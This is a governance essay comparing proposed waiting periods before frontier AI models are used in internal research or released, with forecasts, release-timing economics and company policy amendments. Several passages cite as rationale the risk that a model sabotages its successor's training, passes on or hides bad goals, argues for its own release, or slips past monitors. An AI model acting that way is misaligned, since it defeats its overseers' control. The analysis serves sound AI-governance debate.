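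The other proposals would give different dates for D. If D's training ended on April 12, Anthropic's 14-day wait would end on April 26, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would end between June 11 and July 11. But the company might argue that training ended on April 1 and that the later work was only a repair, which would move each of those dates 11 days earlier. That argument would not work under the auditor design, because D is a different file with its own filing date.

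### A lag of nine months

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes a far longer delay, under which companies would have to wait at least nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research and development. The paper presents both the policy and the nine-month figure as tentative.

On December 5, 2026, such a rule would limit researchers to models that finished training by early March. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, would qualify, but Claude Fable 5, released in June, probably would not. Researchers could still use AI, but their tools would be well behind the models they were building.

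Besides slowing progress, that gap is meant to address the risk that a capable model helping to train its successor might sabotage the research or shape the successor to share its own goals. Lifland and colleagues expect the gap to delay when models become able to do this. A 14-day wait offers much less of this protection, because the model doing the work would usually be nearly as capable as the newest one.

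The rule depends heavily on the date when training ended. A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the proposal, objected that this date would be hard to determine. Companies train a model in several stages and often keep improving it after release. Filing hashes would help, because an auditor could then establish when a particular checkpoint existed without deciding whether its training was complete.

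The rule could also restrict models by capability instead of age. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a version of the lag in which researchers may use any model no more capable than those the company had trained by the cutoff date. The company could then use a new model that was cheaper to run but no more capable. The paper also describes a "freeze", which bars models above a chosen capability level from use in AI research, however long the company waits.

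### Should the clock start only at public release?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but would start a 60-day clock only when the company releases the model to the public, according to AdamYedidia's (2026) summary in *Dwarkesh on public model release*. Patel considers public release risky, but much less so than using the model to build its successor, so he thinks a company should take the smaller risk first. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, would likewise restrict internal AI research to publicly released models, partly so that outsiders can see how capable those models are.

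A public release date is easy to verify, and it removes the dispute about when training ended. But a model can be too dangerous for the public for reasons that matter less inside the company. Anthropic restricted Mythos largely because criminals could use its hacking skills, but those skills are little evidence of whether it would sabotage research. Patel's rule would also give companies a reason to release such models sooner. The waiting period for Anthropic's new models could not begin while its pause on public releases lasted.

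### The designs compared

| Design | What starts the clock? | What does it block? | Length | Who may shorten it? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos review | The first usable version | General use in agentic internal tools | 24 hours, then approval | Anthropic | Anthropic's staff |
| Amodei's proposed law | Probably the end of training | Use in improving future frontier models | 60 to 90 days at first | Nobody named, though an agency may lengthen it | Probably embedded evaluators |
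| Anthropic's commitment | The end of training | Research to make future models more capable | 14 days | Anthropic | Probably embedded evaluators |
| Auditor design | Filing a hash | Internal use other than safety testing | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | The auditor, for one checkpoint and one incident | The auditor |
| Nine-month lag | The end of training | Use in AI research and development | About 9 months | Not settled | Outside auditors |
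| Patel's version | Public release | Use in training a successor | 60 days | Not settled | Not settled |

### How could anyone check?

Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors who work inside an AI company with almost as much access as an employee. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, and expects them to verify that companies keep their commitments. An evaluator could check who has permission to use a new model and ask researchers what they are doing with it, but a few people cannot watch every task on a large company's computers.

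Checking that a company observes the wait would require records of how it uses its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log each computing job's purpose, user, model and hours of chip time. An auditor could then search the log for research jobs that used a model still in its waiting period. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research, including a delay on internal deployment, needs such records because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

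Dean and Larsen think that a company determined to cheat could get around basic logs, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That might be accurate enough for a rule that limits the share of computing power spent on research, but it is less reassuring for a rule that bans a particular use altogether. For a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, and running a finished model for a research team could take far fewer.

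## How much time would an AI waiting period buy?

On December 1 and 2, 2026, two groups of forecasters estimated how much a waiting period would delay the most powerful AI systems if every company obeyed the rule and kept each new model out of AI research for the full wait. For the waits that Amodei has adopted or proposed, their estimates range from about two weeks to about five months.

### Two estimates from one simulation

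The forecasters used three milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) matches the best humans at AI research and so fully automates it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can automate nearly all white-collar work. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Lifland published the AI Futures Project's estimates for SAR and TED-AI, and Gould and Bostock calculated the delay to superintelligence.

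| Milestone | Estimate by | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a wait of 60 to 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | Lifland | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| TED-AI | Lifland | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The total delay can be longer than a single waiting period because every new model has to wait in turn, and the lost time adds up. More models come before TED-AI than before SAR, so TED-AI is delayed longer.

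Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, however small. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could improve its model in small steps and use each new version immediately. The auditor design that annawang proposed partly closes this loophole, because a series of small steps eventually triggers a new wait.

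The two sets of results agree fairly well, but this is only weak evidence that they are correct. Gould and Bostock ran their calculation in the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development. An error in the simulation would affect both estimates, much as bad oil would stop all the clocks in one time lock.

One disputed assumption can move the simulated dates by much more than a waiting period does. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the simulation that separates two skills: getting a small experiment's result to hold up in a large one, and judging whether a better test score means a better model in real use. The second skill is hard to measure and therefore hard to train, and in the variant AI improves at it a sixth as fast as at the first. With no waiting period, TED-AI then arrives in February 2029, compared with June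 2027 if both skills improve equally fast, as the AI Futures Project assumes.

That difference of 20 months is four times the longest delay in the table. A slower takeoff could make waiting periods either more or less useful. Each new model would speed up research by less, so each waiting period would delay the milestone by less, but more models would go through a waiting period before the milestone was reached.

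Whether the delays are small depends on the comparison. In his September essay, Amodei argued that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his own proposal falls well short of that, at 126 days, or about a third of a year. But according to ronbodkin, the AI Futures Project's median forecast for TED-AI is July 2027, only six months after the rule is supposed to start. If Lifland's estimates start from a similar date, 3.5 to 5 extra months would increase the remaining time by more than half.

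### Why the gain is small

Researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra progress they would have made with the new one. Simple arithmetic shows how small this loss can be.

Suppose a new model makes research m times as fast as the old one did, and the company must wait L days before using it. In those L days, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken L/m days with the new one. The wait therefore costs

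L − L/m = L(1 − 1/m)

days of progress.

For example, a project might take 90 days with the old model and 60 with the new one, so that m = 1.5. Under a 14-day wait, researchers work at the old speed for the first 14 days. The remaining work would take another 76 days with the old model, but takes just under 51 with the new one. The whole project takes just under 65 days, so the 14-day wait delays it by less than five days.

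The next table repeats the calculation for other values of m and adds up the cost over six generations of models. It assumes that each model takes longer to build than the wait lasts.

| How much each new model speeds up research | Cost of one 14-day wait | Cost of six 14-day waits | Cost of six 60-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1.2 | 2.3 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| m = 1.5 | 4.7 days | 28 days | 120 days |
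| m = 2 | 7 days | 42 days | 180 days |
| Research stops during the wait | 14 days | 84 days | 360 days |

The bottom row contains the figure Häggström used against Anthropic. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where the company could no longer stop it, and multiplied six by 14 days to get 84 days. He knew this was generous, because it assumed that nobody made progress during the wait, and he thought six generations might be far too many. If research continues and m is 1.5, the company gains only a third of the time he allowed it, which strengthens his complaint.

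The results for m = 1.5 are close to the published estimates, but this is partly luck, because both m and the number of generations are only illustrative. The true value of m may well be lower at present. The doubling in speed that METR found at Anthropic took about a year, according to Ortutay. If four successive models had contributed equally to it, each would have sped up research by a factor of about 1.19, and a 14-day wait would have delayed research by just over two days. Even that estimate is too high if more computing power explains part of the acceleration.

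However, m could rise. If a new model can do a kind of research that the old one can't do at all, going without it for two weeks delays that research by nearly two weeks. A waiting period would therefore have its largest effect when one model is a big advance on the last, which is also when a company would most want to break it.

Lifland's remedy is a longer wait. Another is to limit the computing power that companies spend on research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is the rapid acceleration that may follow once AI automates AI research. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to making models more capable. The cap would cut that share by more than three quarters, whereas a waiting period removes only the advantage of the newest model.

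The estimate for the cap comes from the same forecasters, so it is no more independent than the others. elifland and romeo think the two policies are about equally good but slightly prefer the cap, and they would use both if politics were no obstacle. The cap slows research immediately, while a wait has longer-lasting benefits.

### What could people do with the time?

The wait gives safety testers more time than researchers lose. If m is 1.5, a 14-day wait delays research by less than five days, but testers get the full 14 days with each new model before it starts helping to build the next. A company that wants better testing can therefore get it while slowing progress fairly little. The wait helps less if the goal is for laws, treaties or safety research to catch up with AI, because they gain only the time by which overall progress is delayed.

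How much Amodei, Lifland, Dean and Larsen value a delay of a few months depends on how much work they think remains. Amodei believes companies can build powerful AI safely. He opposes stopping development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first, but he wants to slow down enough to make the right choices. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international agreement. Dean and Larsen say even the year they hope to gain would probably not be enough, and should be used to set up more durable rules.

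If Lifland is right, four months would matter a great deal when they let governments complete a nearly finished agreement, but much less when nobody is negotiating.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

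The figure of 18,000 does not separate serious holes from trivial ones, and Anthropic would presumably have found some of them anyway. But the repairs will still be useful after training resumes. Unlike a wait before internal use, they also make it harder to steal a model's weights.

The six-week delay does little to slow AI. The AI Futures Project's simulation suggests that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research. Its researchers can use the time to find better training methods and apply them in January, so the model should arrive later but be somewhat better than it would have been.

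Ortutay reports that Amodei called the delay "substantial" because the American companies are so close together and Chinese developers are usually no more than six to 12 months behind. He was describing what the company gives up in a race, not how much later dangerous AI arrives. A model that reaches customers six weeks late can lose sales even if the company's research has hardly slowed. But if Lifland's estimate is about right, Anthropic should make up most of the technical progress it loses, so it gives up less than comparing six weeks with a lead of a few months would suggest.

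### How long can defenders stay ahead?

Delaying a public release can give defenders a head start, as Anthropic tried to do with Project Glasswing. The head start ends when criminals can get an equally capable model from any source. If the company waits W days and an equivalent model becomes available elsewhere after G days, the head start lasts for the smaller of W and G, so waiting longer than G days does not extend it.

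A rival company could release an equivalent model, perhaps within weeks. If the rival keeps the model on its own computers, it can at least refuse dangerous requests and ban customers who make them. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, so the release of an equivalent open-weight model is a firmer limit on the time a waiting period buys. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough upper limit on how long defenders can stay ahead.

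That lag was about three months in early December, measured by general capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on a common index and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. The best open-weight model on December 3 was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A rule that delayed only American open-weight models would not have lengthened the defenders' lead, because Kimi was already available.

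Other measures give a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI found that, on its index, open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task each kind of model can complete.

Skill at cybersecurity is the most relevant measure for defenders, and open-weight models seem to be further behind on it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro has come out since, so the gap may have narrowed.

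The scores behind the October figure also give a rough check on Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the open-weight GLM-5.3 at 160 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic shared with selected organizations in April, at 165. So open-weight models had still not caught up after six months, and Anthropic could have withheld Mythos from the public for longer than four months before they cancelled the benefit of waiting.

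OpenAI's GPT-5.5, however, scored 162 and also came out in April. Criminals who could get around OpenAI's safeguards had a model nearly as good from the start, so the defenders' real lead depended heavily on how well those safeguards worked. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests, and a difference of three points may mean little.

Raschka's lags start from the day a closed model became public, although its developer may have had it for some time. This matters when the developer shares the model with defenders before release. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 64 days after Fable's release. If Anthropic had given Fable 5.1 to defenders 60 days before releasing it, they would have had 124 days until an open-weight equivalent appeared. Keeping the model from the public for more than 124 days would have given them no extra time. This assumes that Kimi's developers would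 have finished on the same date regardless of when Fable 5.1 was released. If they had learned from its public answers, a later release would have delayed Kimi too.

A regulator can't know G when it sets the waiting period. The measured lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, then drops immediately. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4 and had grown to 93 by December 3. A 30-day wait before release would probably give defenders the full 30 days against open-weight models, but a one-year wait would almost certainly outlast the defenders' lead.

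## Can a compulsory delay make things worse?

Even a short delay looks worth having if it does no harm, but critics see several ways it could. Companies might rush to finish their models so that the waiting period starts sooner. The models available to the public might fall further behind those that companies use in private, and a less careful rival might take the lead.

### Would companies rush to start the clock?

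Qi (2026) argues in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that a required wait before release leads to worse AI models. In Qi's economic model, two companies start work at the same time and each chooses when to release. The longer a company works, the better and less harmful its product becomes, though the gains shrink over time. The first company to release takes a share α of the market, more than half, and keeps it because switching is troublesome for customers. The second gets the rest.

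A product released at time t has quality q(t), and customers value it at v(q(t)). If r is the rate at which later income loses value, going first at time t is worth

α · e^(−rt) · v(q(t)),

and going second at a later time s is worth

(1 − α) · e^(−rs) · v(q(s)).

In Qi's numerical example, the first company gets 70% of the market, r is 10%, and quality rises from 0 toward 1. If one unit of time is a year, a company with no rival would release after about 29 months. A company whose rival had already released would also wait until then, because it could no longer be first. It would have 30% of the market with a good product, worth 0.21. Releasing first at 4.6 months, with 70% of the market and a poor product, is also worth 0.21. After that date each company would rather release first than second, so neither risks waiting and both release at 4.6 months. The public would do best if both waited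 about 32 months, and the companies would also earn more than they do by releasing at 4.6 months.

Qi then adds a regulator who makes each company wait for a period Δ between announcing that its model is finished and releasing it. Development stops at the announcement, much as a drug company cannot change a drug while a regulator reviews it. Qi concludes that the companies would announce earlier by exactly Δ, so they would still release at 4.6 months, but their products would be less finished.

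The paper's own algebra does not support this conclusion. If the companies announce at times a and b, the two values become

α · e^(−r(a + Δ)) · v(q(a)) and (1 − α) · e^(−r(b + Δ)) · v(q(b)).

Both expressions contain the factor e^(−rΔ), because the wait postpones both companies' income equally. The factor cancels, leaving the original comparison with announcement dates in place of release dates. The companies should therefore announce at 4.6 months, when they would otherwise have released, and the public should get the same products Δ later. Qi's appendix cancels the factor but still gives the earlier date.

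The table compares the two answers for a wait of about ten weeks. Its last column gives Qi's measure of welfare, the value to customers minus the harm.

| Rule | Development stops | Release | Quality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.6 months | 4.6 months | 0.32 | −0.59 |
| Ten-week wait, Qi's conclusion | 2.3 months | 4.6 months | 0.17 | −1.14 |
| Ten-week wait, corrected | 4.6 months | 6.9 months | 0.32 | −0.58 |
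| Best minimum standard | 32 months | 32 months | 0.93 | 0.71 |

With the correction, the wait makes almost no difference. It helps very slightly here because it postpones products that do more harm than good when released this early. If they did more good than harm, postponing them would be a small loss.

Companies could still rush if a rival's release date did not move. Suppose a foreign company that the rule does not cover will release its model on June 1. An American company with a 70-day wait would have to finish by March 23 to match it, and would lose ten weeks of work. The danger Qi describes is therefore real when a rule binds only some competitors.

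The assumption that development stops also fits AI poorly. Under the auditor design described earlier, a company can go on training while a checkpoint waits, so it loses almost nothing by filing one early. Qi accepts that delays need not backfire if development can continue, and expects better products in that case. But if a company can announce one version and release another, it can announce months ahead and still release on the date it had planned. The wait would then change nothing, which is a good reason to count it from a particular checkpoint rather than from an announcement.

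Qi prefers a minimum quality standard, which forbids release until the product is good enough. In the example, a standard of 0.93 makes both companies work for the full 32 months, because neither can get ahead by stopping early. But a regulator would have to know the right level and be able to measure it. Qi acknowledges that the European bodies writing technical standards for AI have repeatedly run late, and that a standard nobody can define may amount to a delay. Companies could also release first in a country that had no standard.

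Qi's analysis of both policies also assumes that a better model is always safer. This is reasonable when the danger is that a model gives wrong medical advice. But Anthropic was worried about Claude Mythos because it was good at hacking, and several more months of training could have made it more dangerous. A standard for such a model would have to measure safety separately from quality.

### Does a delay leave the public further behind?

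*Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying only public release. It describes a hypothetical company that uses a model with bad goals to automate its research. The successor may acquire those goals, and by the time it is ready for release, it may be capable enough to hide them or to argue successfully for its own release. Customers and competition will add to the pressure for release. A safety check just before public release would then come too late, because the company would already have taken the decisive step of letting the earlier model do the research.

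A long delay leaves officials and outside researchers basing their decisions on older models, and it keeps the most powerful models in the hands of a few people. The essay's recommendation is tentative, and its author is far from sure that laws delaying release do more harm than good.

METR had made a related argument in January 2025. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, which makes sense because the main danger is to the customer. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens have to take precautions long before they have anything to sell, since theft or an accident could harm people outside the laboratory. METR puts powerful AI in the same class as pathogens. It still wants tests before release, but it also wants companies to test before widespread internal use, secure the model weights and disclose what their unreleased models can do.

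Companies may also have a reason to release less. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company might keep its best models to itself for competitive gain, and might never release some models. They feared that it could gather a great deal of power this way without anyone outside noticing.

Brinton measured the gap between Anthropic's best internal model and the best one available to the public on each day from late February to late September 2026, using a METR chart of the company's models' scores on a capability index called AECI. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Claude Fable was off the market, so the government's restriction on Fable widened the gap a little. The chart covers only one company, and it dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, which leaves out any earlier use by small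 teams.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. One reason is that the same lag leaves a public model further behind when models improve faster. A public model that lags by five months is five points behind if models improve by one point a month, and ten points behind if they improve by two. Patel also expects the lag to lengthen, because the work on safeguards, interfaces and legal questions needed for a release slows research, and because a company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current model.

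Brinton's proposal to allow only publicly released models into AI research has no minimum wait, so a company could release a model in the morning and use it for research that afternoon. This would close the gap but do little to slow progress, and Brinton agrees that it would not be enough by itself. Patel would require a wait of at least 90 days after public release, not the 60 that AdamYedidia's summary gave.

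The best reply to these arguments is that public release helps criminals. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that holding a model back probably reduces misuse for weeks or months. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because public use also teaches people about the risks and lets more defenders prepare. The essay says the largest drawback of release may instead be that rivals can use the model in their own research or train their models on its answers. Companies could reduce this problem by making the public version refuse such work, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

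Patel replies that if a company's monitors cannot catch a user who is making a bioweapon, they may also miss a model that is tampering with its successor's training data. This argument is persuasive about monitors but less so about other safeguards. Among millions of outside users, some will keep trying prompts until the model helps them do harm, while a company's own researchers have much less reason to.

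A wait that also covers internal research can remove the objection if it lasts at least as long as the delay in release. Suppose a company finishes a model on January 1 and may not release it for 90 days. With no internal wait, the company can use the model to help build its successor for all 90 days while the public has no access to it. A 14-day internal wait reduces that to 76 days, and a 90-day wait reduces it to zero. Anthropic's research wait is too short to meet this condition, because it lasts 14 days and the company's pause on releases has no end date. Even with equal waits, outsiders would not know what the model could do unless the company disclosed it, so METR's advice would still apply.

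### Does waiting hand the lead to someone else?

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that safety depends on a lead. A company can monitor its models closely, or stop when something looks wrong, only if its rivals are some way behind. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Qi's model supports a similar conclusion, since adding more competitors makes the companies release even earlier.

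Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause or delay its models if safety measures fell behind. As Qi recounts, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept going.

Amodei extends the argument to countries because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies can build AI safely.

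These are reasons against stopping, but they don't rule out a wait that everyone observes. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, with help from their governments, and that those governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He argued that companies could slow down together without giving up their commercial position or the American lead. The lead would survive only if the slowdown delays American companies by less time than they are ahead.

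The earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long a wait is too long. If each new model speeds up research by half, six 14-day waits delay progress by 28 days, six 60-day waits by 120 days, and six 90-day waits by 180 days. A six-month lead over China, the low end of Amodei's estimate, would shrink to about five months with the 14-day waits and about two months with the 60-day waits, and it would disappear with the 90-day waits.

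This subtraction assumes that Chinese developers would keep progressing at the same speed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) disputes that assumption. Some Chinese progress depends on American models, especially through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of Chinese progress depended on American models. If American developers lost 180 days of progress, Chinese developers would lose 60, and the lead would shrink by 120 days instead of 180.

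Lifland favors many years of slowdown, but he accepts that competition limits what one country can do alone, so he wants the slowdown to be based on an agreement with China. The United States would still pause first, partly to show China that it was serious. If China refused and was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

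Häggström thinks a developer should delay regardless of what its rivals do. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and writes that Amodei's plan amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop. The comparison leaves out competition, because stopping makes the driver safe but leaves a company exposed to whatever its competitors build.

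He is partly right that a company gains time by waiting alone. Suppose the leading company is 90 days ahead of the next one, which neither speeds up nor slows down. If waiting sets the leader back 28 days, the first dangerous model arrives 28 days later. If waiting sets it back 120 days, that model arrives only 90 days later, because the rival builds it first. So a company waiting alone can give everyone more time, up to the length of its lead, but waiting uses up that lead.

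The essayist Scott Alexander would have the more careful AI companies save their lead over rivals for later. He was arguing against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position that Häggström supports. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes the alternative that Alexander wants to keep open, in which these companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, then use their lead to make it safer, and release it only just before less careful rivals caught up. A month of safety work might well achieve more at that stage than earlier, because researchers could study the dangerous model itself.

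Buterin objects that a company that plans to speed up now and wait later is in practice following the same plan as people who simply want their own side to win, since both speed up believing they are the good side. The plan also has the weakness that Strotz found in plans generally, because the company promises to be patient later, when the reward for going ahead will be largest.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with Alexander but points out that Alexander also supports a global pause.

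*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a compromise in which one company pauses publicly and resumes if the others do not follow. During the pause, its researchers would work on safety and on products. A company could likewise adopt a 60-day waiting period for its next two models and return to 14 days if no rival had matched it. On the earlier assumptions, the two longer waits would delay its progress by 40 days instead of nine, so the company would risk about a month of its lead. It would have to judge whether its rivals had really followed, and Irving warns that companies are not used to acting on such ambiguous evidence.

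### How length and coverage change the objections

| Objection | Wait of 14 days | Wait of 60 to 90 days | Wait of nine months or more | Effect of covering internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies rush to start the clock | Weak | Serious if some rivals are exempt | Severe if some rivals are exempt | Little, but a separate clock for each checkpoint helps |
| The public falls further behind | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Disappears if the internal wait is at least as long as the release delay |
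| A rival takes the lead | Minor | Could use up a six-month lead | Probably needs an international agreement | Gets worse |

Extending a release delay to internal research therefore solves one problem but worsens another, because the company then falls behind technically as well as losing sales. Under Patel's version, rivals could also start learning from a new model 90 days before its developer was allowed to use it for research. A law could impose the same wait on every American company, but not on developers in China.

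## Can the people inside an AI company cancel the wait?

Insiders can end a waiting period early by changing the rule, by interpreting it so narrowly that it no longer applies, or by breaking it. A company's board can change its own policy in a single meeting, which may take less time than the three hours the Northampton robbers needed to get a combination out of one cashier.

### Changing the rule

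Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy for frontier models. These policies mostly set conditions for going ahead rather than fixed waits. But a company that adopted a wait would probably write it into such a policy, and could then amend it like any other part of the policy.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of the directors but cannot veto changes to the policy. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it could announce that a wait had ended and start using the model an hour later. Even these rules may not cover the 14-day wait, because Anthropic announced it four months after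 the July version of the policy took effect, and Amodei wrote only that the company hopes to formalize such steps over time.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board may reverse. The group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a decision by withholding its advice.

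OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. A board committee oversees material changes to it, and OpenAI publishes them within 30 days of making them. If OpenAI cancelled a 14-day wait on the first day, the public might not find out until 16 days after the wait would have ended.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves updates to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not name, and sets no notice period. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that version, calls the framework's new governance section thin.

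All three companies also allow themselves to relax their precautions if a rival is less careful. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change, and it must stay stricter than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the clause when it appeared. Google's staff may consider what similar models are already available when they judge whether the risk of a release is acceptable, without having to meet conditions like OpenAI's.

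| Company | Who decides on a change? | When does the public hear? | What if a rival is less careful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board | By the day it takes effect | Anthropic may go ahead without meeting its own recommended standard |
| OpenAI | The chief executive, subject to the board | Within 30 days afterwards, for the legal framework | OpenAI may relax, on four conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed governance bodies | No set time | Google may count the rival's model when judging risk |

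These clauses are reasonable for public release, since holding back a model achieves little once people can get an equivalent elsewhere. They are much harder to justify for a wait before a model is used in internal research, because a rival's carelessness does not make a company's own model any safer for building its successor, and the only reason left to relax the wait is to keep up with the rival.

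### What happened to one promise

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began with it twenty months later.

By then Anthropic had loosened the terms. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six. On May 14, 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its next level of security had to withstand. Eight days later it activated that level for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it excluded these insiders because the few employees able to steal the weights did not add much to the risks in question.

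In February 2026, after 29 months, Anthropic withdrew the promise itself. Its current policy separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises a delay if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe and it cannot match them. Neither promise applies when several companies are close in capability and one of them is careless, which is the situation that most worried Anthropic.

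Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the promise before having to sacrifice anything to keep it. Withdrawing a commitment openly is better than breaking it in secret, but this one never bound the company when it would have mattered most.

The rewrite did add some oversight. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must both approve the company's risk assessment if comparisons with rivals play a major part in a decision to go ahead. A later version let the trust demand an outside review. Anthropic paused its releases in November 2026 under a policy that no longer contained the original promise, so a policy's text is an imperfect guide to what a company will do.

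OpenAI put off writing part of its rules until it needed them. In 2025 it had no full plan for models with "Critical" capabilities, its highest risk level, and expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced the same day that it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. The new rules may well be stricter, but a company that waits until a model is nearly ready writes its rules when it is most tempted to release the model.

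### Reading the rule narrowly

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, and only to research aimed at improving future models. Someone has to interpret both phrases. A new model that beat Anthropic's previous best but only equaled OpenAI's would advance the company's frontier but not the industry's. The second phrase is even harder to interpret, as these invented examples show.

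| Task for the new model | Why it might have to wait | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the program that runs training experiments | Experiments will finish sooner | It is routine maintenance |
| Make existing models run 20% faster | Researchers can use the computing power this saves | The aim is to cut costs |
| Write tests for dishonest behavior | Engineers could train the next model on them | It is safety research |

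The person who wants to do the work usually also describes its purpose. If the 14-day wait became part of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer would settle doubtful cases. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers an ambiguous model, but neither the officer nor the group is independent of its company.

More exact wording helps but can still produce surprises. Several of Anthropic's commitments begin only when its models could replace its whole research staff or when AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. The company adjusted the second test in April and July 2026. The test now requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much.

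Suppose models used to improve by 10 points a year. Without AI's help they would now improve by only 5, but with it they still improve by 10. AI has doubled the pace, but the commitments do not begin, because progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic's reason is that the test is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and there is none here. METR found that AI's help had made the company's models improve nearly twice as fast, which is close enough to doubling that a small difference could decide whether the commitments begin.

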